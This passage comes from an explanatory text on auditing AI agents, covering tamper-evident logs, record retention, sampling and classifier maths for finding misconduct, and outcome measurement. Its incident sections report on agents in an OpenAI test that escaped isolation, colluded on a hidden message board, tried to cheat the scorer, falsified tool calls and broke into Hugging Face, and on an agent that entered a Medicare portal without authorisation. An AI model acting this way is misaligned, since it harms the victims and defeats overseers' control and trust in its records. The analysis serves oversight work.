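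The records also take up little storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full version uses 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log. At four events per payment, the shop's 6,000 monthly payments would need about 12 megabytes, not counting the full text of messages.

### What an intact record leaves open

An unbroken chain doesn't prove that every event was recorded. If an employee approves a refund by telephone, or the agent pays through a route that bypasses the recorder, no entry is made and the chain stays unbroken. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their system's goals. They suggest that protected hardware could one day let outsiders confirm that the recording software was running unmodified, though that wouldn't be an absolute guarantee.

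The shop can more easily compare its log with the payment company's statement. If the statement lists 6,000 payments and the log 5,940, the log is missing 60. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another proposal to the IETF, applies the same idea more widely. In its design, the user's side, the agent and the outside service each record their own part. The service records the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. The design also keeps the recorder separate from the agent, because an agent's records of itself aren't enough to convince a third party.

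The chain also doesn't prove that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. The lender's log would still preserve the court judgment that belongs to somebody else. An intruder who takes control of the machine can add false entries with valid hashes and signatures.

Sharif's proposal deals with a narrower version of this problem. For high-risk systems, it requires an entry recording the authorisation before any money moves, because an entry written after a payment can't show that anyone checked the payment beforehand. An outside timestamp can help confirm when that entry existed, but not whether the authorisation was justified.

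A deposit protects only the entries that existed when the shop made it. With one deposit each evening, the owner could rewrite that day's 200 or so payments before sending the hash. Hourly deposits would reduce the number at risk to about eight on average. An operator can also delay a deposit on purpose, so someone outside has to notice when one fails to arrive.

### The Post Office Horizon case

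The UK's Post Office scandal shows how much harm can result when one party holds a record, interprets it and insists that it is correct. Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied for Post Office branches, had faults that made money appear to be missing. The Post Office used Horizon's figures to prosecute the subpostmasters who ran the branches. Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, reports roughly 1,000 wrongful prosecutions and convictions across the UK between 1999 and 2015.

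The public inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He found that some senior and less senior employees knew, or should have known, that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 could make errors. For practical purposes, he wrote, the Post Office still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, he spoke of "misplaced reliance" on the system. The report also found that 59 victims had contemplated suicide and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what they suffered.

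That volume covers the human impact and compensation. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry plans to publish the remaining volumes together. Williams (2026) described that work in July 2026 in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that Williams was "still some months away" from publication.

The law made the figures harder to challenge. Until a 1999 Act repealed the requirement, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer was working properly. Afterwards, the courts presumed that it was unless there was evidence otherwise. A subpostmaster therefore had to cast doubt on software she didn't control, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the information about its faults. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change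 this presumption.

Tamper evidence would have solved only part of the problem. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs could cause apparent shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. A hash chain with outside deposits might have exposed remote changes to old entries. It wouldn't have exposed a bug that recorded a false shortfall, and a prosecutor could have presented the unbroken chain as proof that the figures were reliable. The subpostmasters also needed the error reports, and someone independent of the Post Office to interpret them.

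### What can be recovered when logs are missing

Logs can also disappear or become separated from the text they describe. An agent's answer may end up in an email or a report with no sign of which system wrote it. Nian and colleagues tested a method designed for this situation, called *implicit execution tracing*, which hides statistical signals in the text. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) explains that each agent has a secret key that influences how it generates text, and the auditor holds a register of the keys.

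For intact text, the method matched 82–87% of *tokens* (words or parts of words) to the right agent. It also recovered the order in which the agents had contributed, with a similarity score of 0.912 to 0.949, where 1 would be a perfect match.

On text stripped of agent identifiers, the method scores 22–24%, while other methods score 0% to 4.17%. This isn't necessarily a fall from the first figure, because the researchers describe the first as attribution of tokens and the second as attribution at the level of agents. If the second were simply the share of correct guesses, choosing at random among the four to six agents in each test would score about the same, 17% to 25%. The near-zero scores of the other methods suggest a stricter measure. The 22–24% is still hard to reconcile with the claim in *When Only the Final Text Survives* that attribution stays accurate after identities are removed,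 and it is too low to justify blaming a particular agent.

The method works only if the operator built it in before the agents wrote anything. Nian and colleagues also say that it can't repair an altered record or check whether an agent followed a policy. A shop that lost its refund log would do better to start with payment statements, order records and employees' emails.

### How long to keep records

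A record is no use if the deployer deletes it before anyone asks for it. Once the AI Act's logging duties apply, providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep their logs for at least six months, but people often have much longer to bring a claim. Germany's Civil Code ordinarily allows three years from the end of the year in which the claim arose and the claimant learned of the grounds for it. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives an applicant five years to sue a lender for discrimination.

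Suppose the lender is in Germany and, on 10 March 2028, refuses the applicant with the false court judgment. It deletes the log six months later, on 10 September. In November another lender refuses her too, and tells her about the judgment. If she has an ordinary claim against the first lender, she can bring it until the end of 2031. But the log entry showing that the lender had matched the judgment to her by name alone was deleted two months before she learned of the judgment. The deletion could also hurt the lender, because if it did check her date of birth, it can no longer prove it.

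The Act sets six months only as a minimum, and financial services law may require longer. Sharif recommends 12 months for high-risk systems, to leave time for audits and investigations. Keeping logs that long would have preserved the record in this example, but not if she had learned of the judgment the following spring. Twelve months is also too short for the lender's own analysis of defaults, which takes two years.

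There are good reasons not to keep everything, though. Only 200 of the lender's 4,000 refused applicants appeal, so keeping every file for four years would mean storing the debts and incomes of 3,800 people who don't, and a thief could steal all the files at once. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than the data's purpose requires.

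A reasonable compromise is to keep a short record of each decision until the deadline for suing has passed, delete bulky material such as full messages sooner, and suspend deletion of records about anyone who complains. No ordinary schedule would cover every case. In 2026, for example, the Horizon inquiry was still working on prosecutions that began in 1999.

### Weighing privacy against evidence

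How long records are kept matters less if they contain less. Sharif's proposal bars raw inputs and outputs from the audit log, which stores only their hashes, so a thief who copied the log would learn much less about customers. But a hash can only confirm the contents of a document that somebody still has. If the lender kept the hash of an application but deleted the application, no reviewer could find the false judgment.

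Hashes don't always hide short entries either. Someone who knows that a field holds a whole number of euros between 1 and 500 can hash all 500 possibilities and see which one matches, unless the recorder added a secret value before hashing. Sharif allows operators to keep the raw data in a separate system with its own access controls, linked to the log by entry number. For the lender, this is much better than keeping only hashes.

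Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of their records because its form varies between models, it can raise privacy problems, and providers may forbid customers to log it. An investigator therefore loses clues, such as a sentence in which the agent writes that a customer isn't entitled to a refund. The shop could keep this text for a few weeks if its contract allows.

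Employees have privacy interests too, and may reasonably object to a permanent list of everything they approved. Sharif recommends recording a pseudonym or a role instead of a name. A role is too vague for most disputes, since "refund clerk" doesn't show which of ten clerks approved the payment. A stable pseudonym such as "employee 14" is better, provided someone outside the refund team keeps the list matching pseudonyms to names and opens it only for a stated reason.

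Deployers can also restrict access to individual entries. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, each event has its own encryption key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the other events. This works while both sides cooperate, but anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch, perhaps through a court order, can derive the key to every event in it. There is also a risk that the deployer will choose which events to disclose, so the auditor should choose them instead.

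Deleting an entry on request breaks the chain. Sharif proposes a *tombstone*, which replaces the entry's contents but keeps its number, time and original hash, so that a checker can accept the break. A dishonest operator could use tombstones to remove embarrassing entries, so an auditor should compare them with the deletion requests people actually sent. Bindschaedler and colleagues would instead destroy the encryption keys, including the batch key from which the software could recompute the others. They don't claim this satisfies the GDPR in every case.

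Much routine supervision doesn't require reading individual cases. The shop's owner can count refunds by week, product and amount without opening any messages, which protects customers' privacy and takes less work. But an average can hide one thief, and a total for a group of one can identify that person. Totals also can't show whether an employee approved a particular €120 refund, so someone must still be able to open the entry if there is a dispute.

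Some model providers go further and offer business customers contracts under which the provider stores no prompts or answers after the model has replied. The provider then can't leak the text, train a model on it or hand it to a court, and some hospitals and law firms might not use the model on any other terms. But the provider also can't reread the text if it later learns of misuse, or search past conversations for one attacker who used many accounts. The shop could accept such a contract and keep its own log, but that log would be the only copy, and a customer who disputed a refund would have to rely on it.

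## Finding misconduct in the records

An intact log of 6,000 refunds is useful only if somebody finds the few that shouldn't have happened. At one minute per entry, reading the whole log would take the shop 100 hours a month, and a company whose agents take millions of actions couldn't read everything. Deployers have to select few enough entries for people to read carefully, which they can do with fixed rules, automated classifiers, random samples and reports from outside.

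### Four ways to search a log

A fixed rule is a query that a computer runs on every entry. The shop could list each refund above €50 that has no earlier approval, and each customer who received more than €50 in one day. The second query would find the agent that splits a blocked €120 refund into €50, €50 and €20. A correctly written rule finds every case that fits its description if the log contains the necessary fields, but it misses misconduct that its writer didn't foresee.

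A classifier estimates how likely it is that an entry or a whole trace contains misconduct. The classifier is often a language model given the trace and a description of what to look for. It can detect cases that are hard to express as a rule, such as an agent that pays an undeserved refund to end an argument, but it also misses some misconduct and flags some acceptable behaviour.

People who read a random sample of the records may notice a problem that nobody has described yet, and they can estimate how common it is. They work slowly, though, and will probably miss anything rare.

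Outsiders notice some problems first because they suffer the harm. A customer may report a missing refund, or another company may trace an intrusion back to the deployer's agent. Receiving these reports takes little effort, but somebody has to read them promptly.

### How many traces to read

Suppose the agent misbehaves in a share p of its traces, and a reader picks traces at random. The chance that one trace is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n traces are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, this must be no more than 5%:

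(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Rate of the behaviour | Traces to read | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |

A good approximation for small rates is 3/p, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

By the same formula, if the shop reads 299 random traces and finds nothing, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. But a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 60 bad payments among 6,000, so the shop can't conclude that nothing happened. Deployers can use this calculation when they set an agent's permissions, and auditors can use it when they plan a sample, but only if its assumptions hold.

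The formula assumes that the draws are independent, so each trace has the same chance p of containing the behaviour, whatever the other draws contained. Drawing at random from the whole month's log nearly satisfies this, even if all the misconduct happened on one weekend. Taking 300 tool calls from only 30 conversations violates it, because calls in the same conversation tend to be good or bad together. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of entries from each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With ten calls per conversation and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 calls give about as much information as 55 independent ones. Finding no misconduct in them would then rule out a rate of 6% but not 1%.

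The formula also assumes that the reader recognises misconduct every time. If she notices only 70% of the cases she reads, she needs 427 traces instead of 299 to have the same chance of finding a behaviour that occurs in 1% of traces. She needs fewer traces when the log is small, because she never reads the same one twice. If six of the shop's 6,000 payments are bad, she needs to read about 2,360 of them instead of 2,995.

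### Why most alarms are false

Reading records at random will rarely find a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 actions, so a deployer needs a classifier. Suppose a large deployer's agents take 1,000,000 actions a month, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
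| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are true, or about one in 112. When misconduct is rare, even a small error rate on harmless actions produces far more false alarms than true ones. This is called the *base-rate problem*. At three minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need 504 hours, about three months of full-time work, to check one month's alarms. She might also become careless after dismissing a hundred in a row.

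A classifier that caught all 100 harmful actions would barely change this, since it would add only ten true alarms. Reducing the false alarms helps much more. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless actions instead of 1%, there would be about 1,090 alarms, and one in 12 would be true.

Nian and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 1.2% for Aegis, so the assumed 1% isn't pessimistic. At 1.2%, the operator would get about 12,000 false alarms a month.

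### Second stages and stakes

The operator can send the 10,089 alarms to a second, slower check that reads the whole trace instead of a single action. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 581 alarms, of which 81, or about one in seven, are true. A person can review all 581 in 29 hours. However, the second check raises the number of harmful actions missed from ten to 19 out of 100.

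This calculation works only if the second check is good at recognising the first one's mistakes. If both use the same language model with slightly different instructions, the second may repeat the first one's errors. If it kept half the false alarms, the reviewer would still have about 5,000 to read.

A deployer can also read a larger share of the entries where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose the shop has time to read 300 of its 6,000 payments. A simple random sample would include about 250 of the 5,000 small refunds and 50 of the 1,000 larger ones. If 2% of the larger refunds involve misconduct, the sample has a 64% chance of containing at least one such case. If the shop reads 150 from each group instead, that chance rises to 95%. The chance of finding a case among the small refunds would also be 95% if 2% of them involved misconduct.

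The shop must undo this weighting when it calculates an overall rate. Small refunds make up five-sixths of all payments. If the shop finds three bad payments among the 150 small refunds (2%) and six among the 150 larger ones (4%), it should estimate the overall rate as 5/6 × 2% + 1/6 × 4%, which is about 2.3%, rather than 9/300 (3%).

### What the Hugging Face records established

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment it intended to isolate from the internet. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model had caused them.

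In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes how its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, and had also found one of OpenAI's server names while investigating. It took both companies' records to identify the intruder and the victim.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws mainly on a store of more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an improvised message board, and on a set of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

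They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face could hardly have learned this from its own logs.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that matched signs of the intrusion, a selection likely to overrepresent the worst runs. For the third, it added 1,196 that matched a simple text search for the message board. To check how much of the board's activity the transcripts covered, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity. If they traced all 100 messages, they could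 be 95% confident, by the formula above, that less than 3% was missing.

They also checked 30 randomly chosen runs to measure the influence of one agent that had been assigning work to others. Nine of the runs (30%) had received assignments that traced back to that agent. With so few runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 49%.

Many transcripts lacked small parts, and more than 7% contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. The researchers found only small experiments that were easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler falsifications. They also thought it unlikely, but possible, that agents had altered the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. Hashes deposited with an outside party before then could have helped to show whether the board had been altered.

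The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's planned remedies or the earlier incidents in training. METR wants independent investigators to examine root causes too, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR accepts this could take weeks or months.

OpenAI looked back at its training records. In one run that contributed to the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind had risen sharply. A deployer that only counts flagged messages would miss such a change, so it should also track how serious the messages are.

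OpenAI's analysis also suggests where to look for misconduct. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents that worked longer were more likely to join the discussion. The shop could therefore read more of the traces in which its agent couldn't find an order or kept trying after a refusal.

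### How accurate automated reviewers are

Wijk and colleagues couldn't read 1,300 transcripts themselves, since many were millions of tokens long. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, at an estimated cost of $400,000 in credits. They describe the mistakes they noticed but give no overall error rate. One reviewing agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

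A third case shows that second stages can be unreliable too. An agent in the attack had given a harmless-sounding description to a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The reviewing agent that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked another reviewing agent to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. The researchers noticed no lies in the analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, but they weren't confident that they would have detected any.

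They still thought the work could not have been done in the available time without AI help, which is hard to dispute. A sensible compromise is to have the software find passages and a person read the ones a conclusion depends on, with enough of the surrounding trace to understand them.

OpenAI is more positive about its own reviewing software. In preliminary experiments, a system it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The company also claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In both cases, OpenAI is assessing its own products on an incident it had already studied. Its claims don't help a deployer estimate how many harmless actions the systems would flag.

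Nian and colleagues report both a false-alarm rate and a miss rate for Aegis, though it checks single tool calls, not whole transcripts. Aegis caught all 48 attacks in their test, but even if those attacks were a random sample of real ones, its true miss rate could still be as high as 6%.

A deployer should therefore measure its own reviewer's accuracy. False alarms are easy to count because people read the flagged entries anyway, but missed cases are harder to find. The operator with a million actions has ten harmful ones among 989,911 unflagged, and people would have to read about 256,000 of these for a 95% chance of seeing one. Planting invented cases of misconduct in the records takes far less work. If the reviewer catches 59 out of 59, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of cases like those, though real misconduct may look different.

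Bengio and colleagues see a wider problem in that people may struggle to verify oversight as developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) adds that when many agents interact, oversight can become overloaded before humans can intervene.

### The Services Australia portal

OpenAI began a wider review of its agents' behaviour after the Hugging Face incident and found an older case. On 18 June 2026, an internal agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The government agency Services Australia runs the portal, which held aggregated figures, not individual claims or medical histories. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that this may be the first known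 case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

The government's systems didn't detect the access. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia at 2.42am on 10 September, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the message at 2.12pm the next day, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

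Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the usual count of 84 days from access to notification. That count mixes time zones, because it was already 19 June in eastern Australia when the access happened. In a single time zone, the interval was about 83 days.

OpenAI could tell Services Australia from its records that the agent had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The reliability of that finding depends on how complete OpenAI's records are, so it makes sense to compare them with the portal's own. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government started a forensic investigation, with help from its signals intelligence agency, to find out which other systems the agent had affected. Ministers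 soon described the agent's contact with three other websites as normal. In late September, the investigation had not yet established why the government's systems had missed the breach.

### Detection delay

*Detection delay* is the time from the start of misconduct until someone with the authority to stop it recognises it. An alert alone shouldn't count as the end of the delay. Before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents using the message board during a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, responders found a serious compromise of an internal service. They took the service offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the breach began four days later.

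Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI failed to notice and act on several signs. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. If the first alert had counted as detection, the company would have appeared to be two weeks early.

The two incidents look quite different once the delay is split into stages.

| Stage | Hugging Face | Services Australia portal |
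|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's recognition | 9 days (11 to 20 July) | At most 55 days (18 June to 12 August) |
| From recognition to telling the victim | Same day | At least 29 days (12 August to 10 September) |
| From telling the victim to public disclosure | 1 day | 14 days (10 to 24 September) |

A single total would hide that, in the portal case, OpenAI knew about the breach for at least four weeks without telling the agency. Better classifiers can shorten only the first stage, detection. Someone has to be responsible for the second, notification, and the recipient needs an inbox that people check more than once a day.

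The measured delay also depends on the starting point. In the Hugging Face case, the delay was nine days from the breach but 69 days from the first post on a message board on 12 May. A deployer should choose its starting point before an incident, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose one that makes the delay look shorter.

Detection delay is worth tracking alongside the number of incidents, because a deployer can reduce its incident count by looking less often. A deployer can also lose more money the longer a problem goes unnoticed. If the shop's agent starts paying ten customers a day €30 too much, the shop loses €300 if it notices after one day and €16,500 if it notices after 55. In the Hugging Face attack, agents went from running code on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, so even a careful daily review could have come too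 late.

A deployer can use the sampling formula to plan for a particular detection delay. If the shop reads ten random traces a day and 1% of traces contain a behaviour, the shop has a 95% chance of seeing a case within 30 days. At a rate of 0.1%, reaching the same chance takes 300 days. A shop that keeps its logs for six months would have deleted the earliest evidence by then.

OpenAI has since set itself much shorter targets. It wants to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding worrying activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, it expects them to pause the work. These limits are useful, but they apply only after a monitor has found something, so they wouldn't have shortened the weeks before anyone found the access to the Australian portal.

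An average delay has the same problem, because it includes only the cases that somebody has found. Any average OpenAI calculated before it discovered the portal case would have left that case out. A deployer can partly correct for this by planting test cases at known times and reporting how many its staff found within a day, a week and a month, counting any they never found as failures.

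## Measuring whether decisions turned out well

A lender can follow all its rules and still refuse thousands of people who would have repaid. It can't find them by searching its logs, because the entries show nothing wrong. To learn how its decisions turned out, a deployer needs information about what happened afterwards and something to compare it with.

### Settling the measurement in advance

The deployer should begin by writing down which outcome matters. "Default" could cover a borrower who pays three weeks late, one who renegotiates and one who stops paying altogether. A lender might count a loan as defaulted if a payment is more than 90 days overdue within 24 months of the loan. If it waits until it has seen the figures to choose a definition, it will be tempted to pick the one that makes the model look best.

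The time at which an outcome is measured matters as much as its definition. Suppose 3% of the lender's loans have defaulted after 12 months and 5% after 24. The lender then introduces a new model, and a year later 3.5% of the new loans have defaulted. The new model may well be doing worse, because only 3% of the old loans had defaulted at the same age. Comparing the 3.5% with the old loans' 24-month figure of 5% would make the new model look better than it is.

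The lender also needs a comparison, since a default rate of 5% could be good or bad. Last year's rate is easy to find, but the economy may have changed since. Comparing with staff decisions from the same period avoids that problem, but staff often get different cases. At the shop, for example, employees handle all the large refunds. The best comparison is usually a held-back group, a random share of cases that the deployer keeps handling the old way, because the cases in the two groups then differ only by chance.

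Suppose the lender sends a random tenth of next year's 10,000 applications to loan officers and the rest to the model, and each approves 60%. Of the model's 5,400 loans, 270 default (5%). Of the officers' 600 loans, 36 default (6%). The model's default rate is one percentage point lower, but the 95% interval for the difference, a range calculated by a method that includes the true value 95 times in 100, runs from a 1-point advantage for the officers to a 3-point advantage for the model. The lender therefore can't yet tell which is better. The comparison would be harder if the approval rates differed, because whoever turns away more borderline applicants will usually have a lower default rate.

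### When a proxy replaces the outcome

Deployers often can't observe the outcome they care about, so they measure something close to it. In a well-known case where this went wrong, American health systems used a commercial tool to pick patients for extra care. The programme was for people with complex medical needs, but the tool predicted patients' future medical costs (Obermeyer et al., 2019).

Two patients might have the same four chronic illnesses, but one sees her doctors regularly and costs $6,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $4,000. A programme offering extra help to everyone above $5,000 would take only the first, although the second is just as ill. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that, because of unequal access to care, white patients had higher costs than equally sick patients from racial minorities, so Black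 patients were less likely to get a place than white patients with the same needs. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, figures that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that Obermeyer and colleagues examined one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

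A standard accuracy test would not have caught this, because the tool's predictions could have matched actual costs very closely. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes the same argument about conventional validity checks, which cost would have passed as a reliable and well-measured quantity. Someone has to ask beforehand whether the target is a fair stand-in for what patients need, and *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes that question.

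Towing can also be a misleading sign of how serious a crash was, because operators of self-driving cars recover any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined federal reports of crashes involving self-driving cars. Only the self-driving car was towed in 791 of them, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Damage doesn't explain the difference, since the self-driving car was disproportionately the one standing still when they collided. When Jang treated every tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes made up 10.3 times as large a share of severe crashes for self-driving cars as for human drivers. No reversing crashes were left in the severe group when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

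A deployer can test a proxy by measuring the real outcome for a small sample. Repayment, for instance, measures the lender's result well but the borrower's poorly, since some people repay by falling behind on their rent. The lender could ask 200 borrowers who repaid whether this happened to them. It should also compare the answers between groups, because a proxy can work well on average and fail badly for one group, as the cost proxy did.

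### A trial with refused applicants

The lender's larger problem is that it has no repayment data for the people it refused. The direct remedy for this problem, known as selective labels, is to lend to some of those people.

Suppose the lender tries this with its smallest loans, of €2,000. The model refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants. The lender picks 60 of the 300 at random and gives them the loan anyway. Two years later, 12 have defaulted and 48, or 80%, have repaid. The best estimate is therefore that about 240 of the 300 would have repaid. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, from 68% to 88%, or roughly 205 to 265 people.

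For its own purposes, the lender could be right to refuse the group as a whole, even though 240 of the 300 people in it would have repaid. Suppose it earns €150 when a borrower repays and loses €1,350 when she defaults. If p is the probability of repayment, the lender breaks even when 150p = 1,350(1 − p), which gives p = 0.90, its threshold. Lending to all 300 would earn €36,000 on the 240 good loans and lose €81,000 on the 60 bad ones, a net loss of €45,000.

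The lender can learn more from the trial by comparing the results with the model's estimates. If the model gave these 60 people an average chance of repaying of 0.80, it was about right. If it gave them 0.65, it was much too pessimistic, and some of them probably belonged above the threshold. Suppose 20 of the 60 scored between 0.85 and 0.90, and 19 of those repaid. That 95% repayment rate suggests that the lender should approve such people, but the interval runs from 76% to 99%, so the true rate could still be below 90%. The lender would need about 140 such loans, with the same 95% repaid, before the bottom of the interval reached 90%.

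### What the trial costs, and to whom

The trial costs the lender €9,000, because it loses €16,200 on the 12 defaults and earns €7,200 on the rest. If people in the upper band do repay 95% of the time, loans to them earn an average of €75 each, so 120 further loans would cover the cost. A lender with thousands of refusals a year could recover the money fairly quickly.

The harm to borrowers is a more serious objection. Twelve people now have a debt they couldn't pay, and perhaps a damaged credit record, after the lender's model had classed them as too risky. The lender can reduce the harm by keeping the loans small, leaving out applicants with the lowest scores, charging no late fees and not reporting trial defaults to credit agencies. It should also tell applicants that it approves some loans as a test. These protections weaken the evidence somewhat, because a trial that leaves out everyone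 who scores below 0.60 provides no information about them, and borrowers who face no late fees may behave differently from ordinary borrowers.

But 48 people got a loan they wanted and could repay. Without a trial, the lender may keep refusing people like them for years without anyone noticing. A small trial close to the threshold therefore seems defensible, but lending to people with a score of 0.30 just to record their defaults does not.

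### When a trial is not permissible

Much of the early research on selective labels dealt with bail. When a judge detains a defendant, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, nobody learns whether he would have appeared for trial or committed another offence, which are the outcomes that courts' risk tools predict. A court can't release defendants at random to find out. Lenders face a similar limit in some countries, where consumer-credit rules forbid lending to people who are unlikely to repay.

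Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) got around this by using differences between judges. Cases reached the judges almost at random, and some judges released far more people than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes their method, called contraction, which showed that algorithms could do better than some of the judges.

The lender could apply this method to loans made before it had a model. Suppose it assigned applications to two officers in order of arrival, so that each got 1,000 similar applicants. The lenient officer approved 800, of whom 80 defaulted, and the strict one approved 600, of whom 40 defaulted. The lender scores the lenient officer's 800 borrowers with the model and removes the 200 with the lowest scores. If 60 of the 80 defaults were among those 200, the remaining 600 loans include only 20 defaults. At the strict officer's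 approval rate, the model would have halved defaults from 40 to 20. This test costs nothing and harms nobody, but it provides no information about the 200 applicants whom the lenient officer refused.

Standard statistical corrections estimate rejected applicants' outcomes by assuming that they resemble approved applicants with the same features. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail, even when the data contain everything that the decision-maker saw. One reason is that a fixed threshold, like the lender's, can leave no similar approved applicants. If nobody who scores below 0.90 ever gets a loan, there are no borrowers with a score of 0.70 to base an estimate on.

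De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using agreement between experts instead. If experienced officers consistently refuse a certain kind of applicant, the lender can treat those applicants as likely defaulters and fill in their missing outcomes accordingly. This is reasonable when the officers have good grounds, but they might also share a prejudice, and the method would then add that prejudice to the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also propose using the technique to check whether a model trained on such records would be unreliable or discriminatory.

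A deployer that trusts none of these assumptions can still report a range. With no assumptions, anywhere from 0 to 300 of the refused applicants would have repaid. If the lender assumes that they would repay no more often than the weakest applicants it approved, 90% of whom repaid, the maximum falls to 270. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) also studied selective labels, and recent research specifies more exactly when narrower answers are possible. When decisions may depend on unrecorded information, such as something a judge notices in court, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for particular ways of scoring errors. It gives single estimates only if the recorded data account for who was selected and every kind of person had some chance of selection. A lender with a strict cut-off does not meet the second condition unless it runs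 a trial.

### When a decision changes its own outcome

So far, the applicant's chance of repaying has been a fixed fact that the lender tries to discover. But a prediction can also change what it predicts. Suppose the lender charges more interest to borrowers with a higher predicted risk, and the higher payments push some of them into default. Let θ be the predicted chance of default and d(θ) the actual one, with

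d(θ) = 0.04 + 0.5θ.

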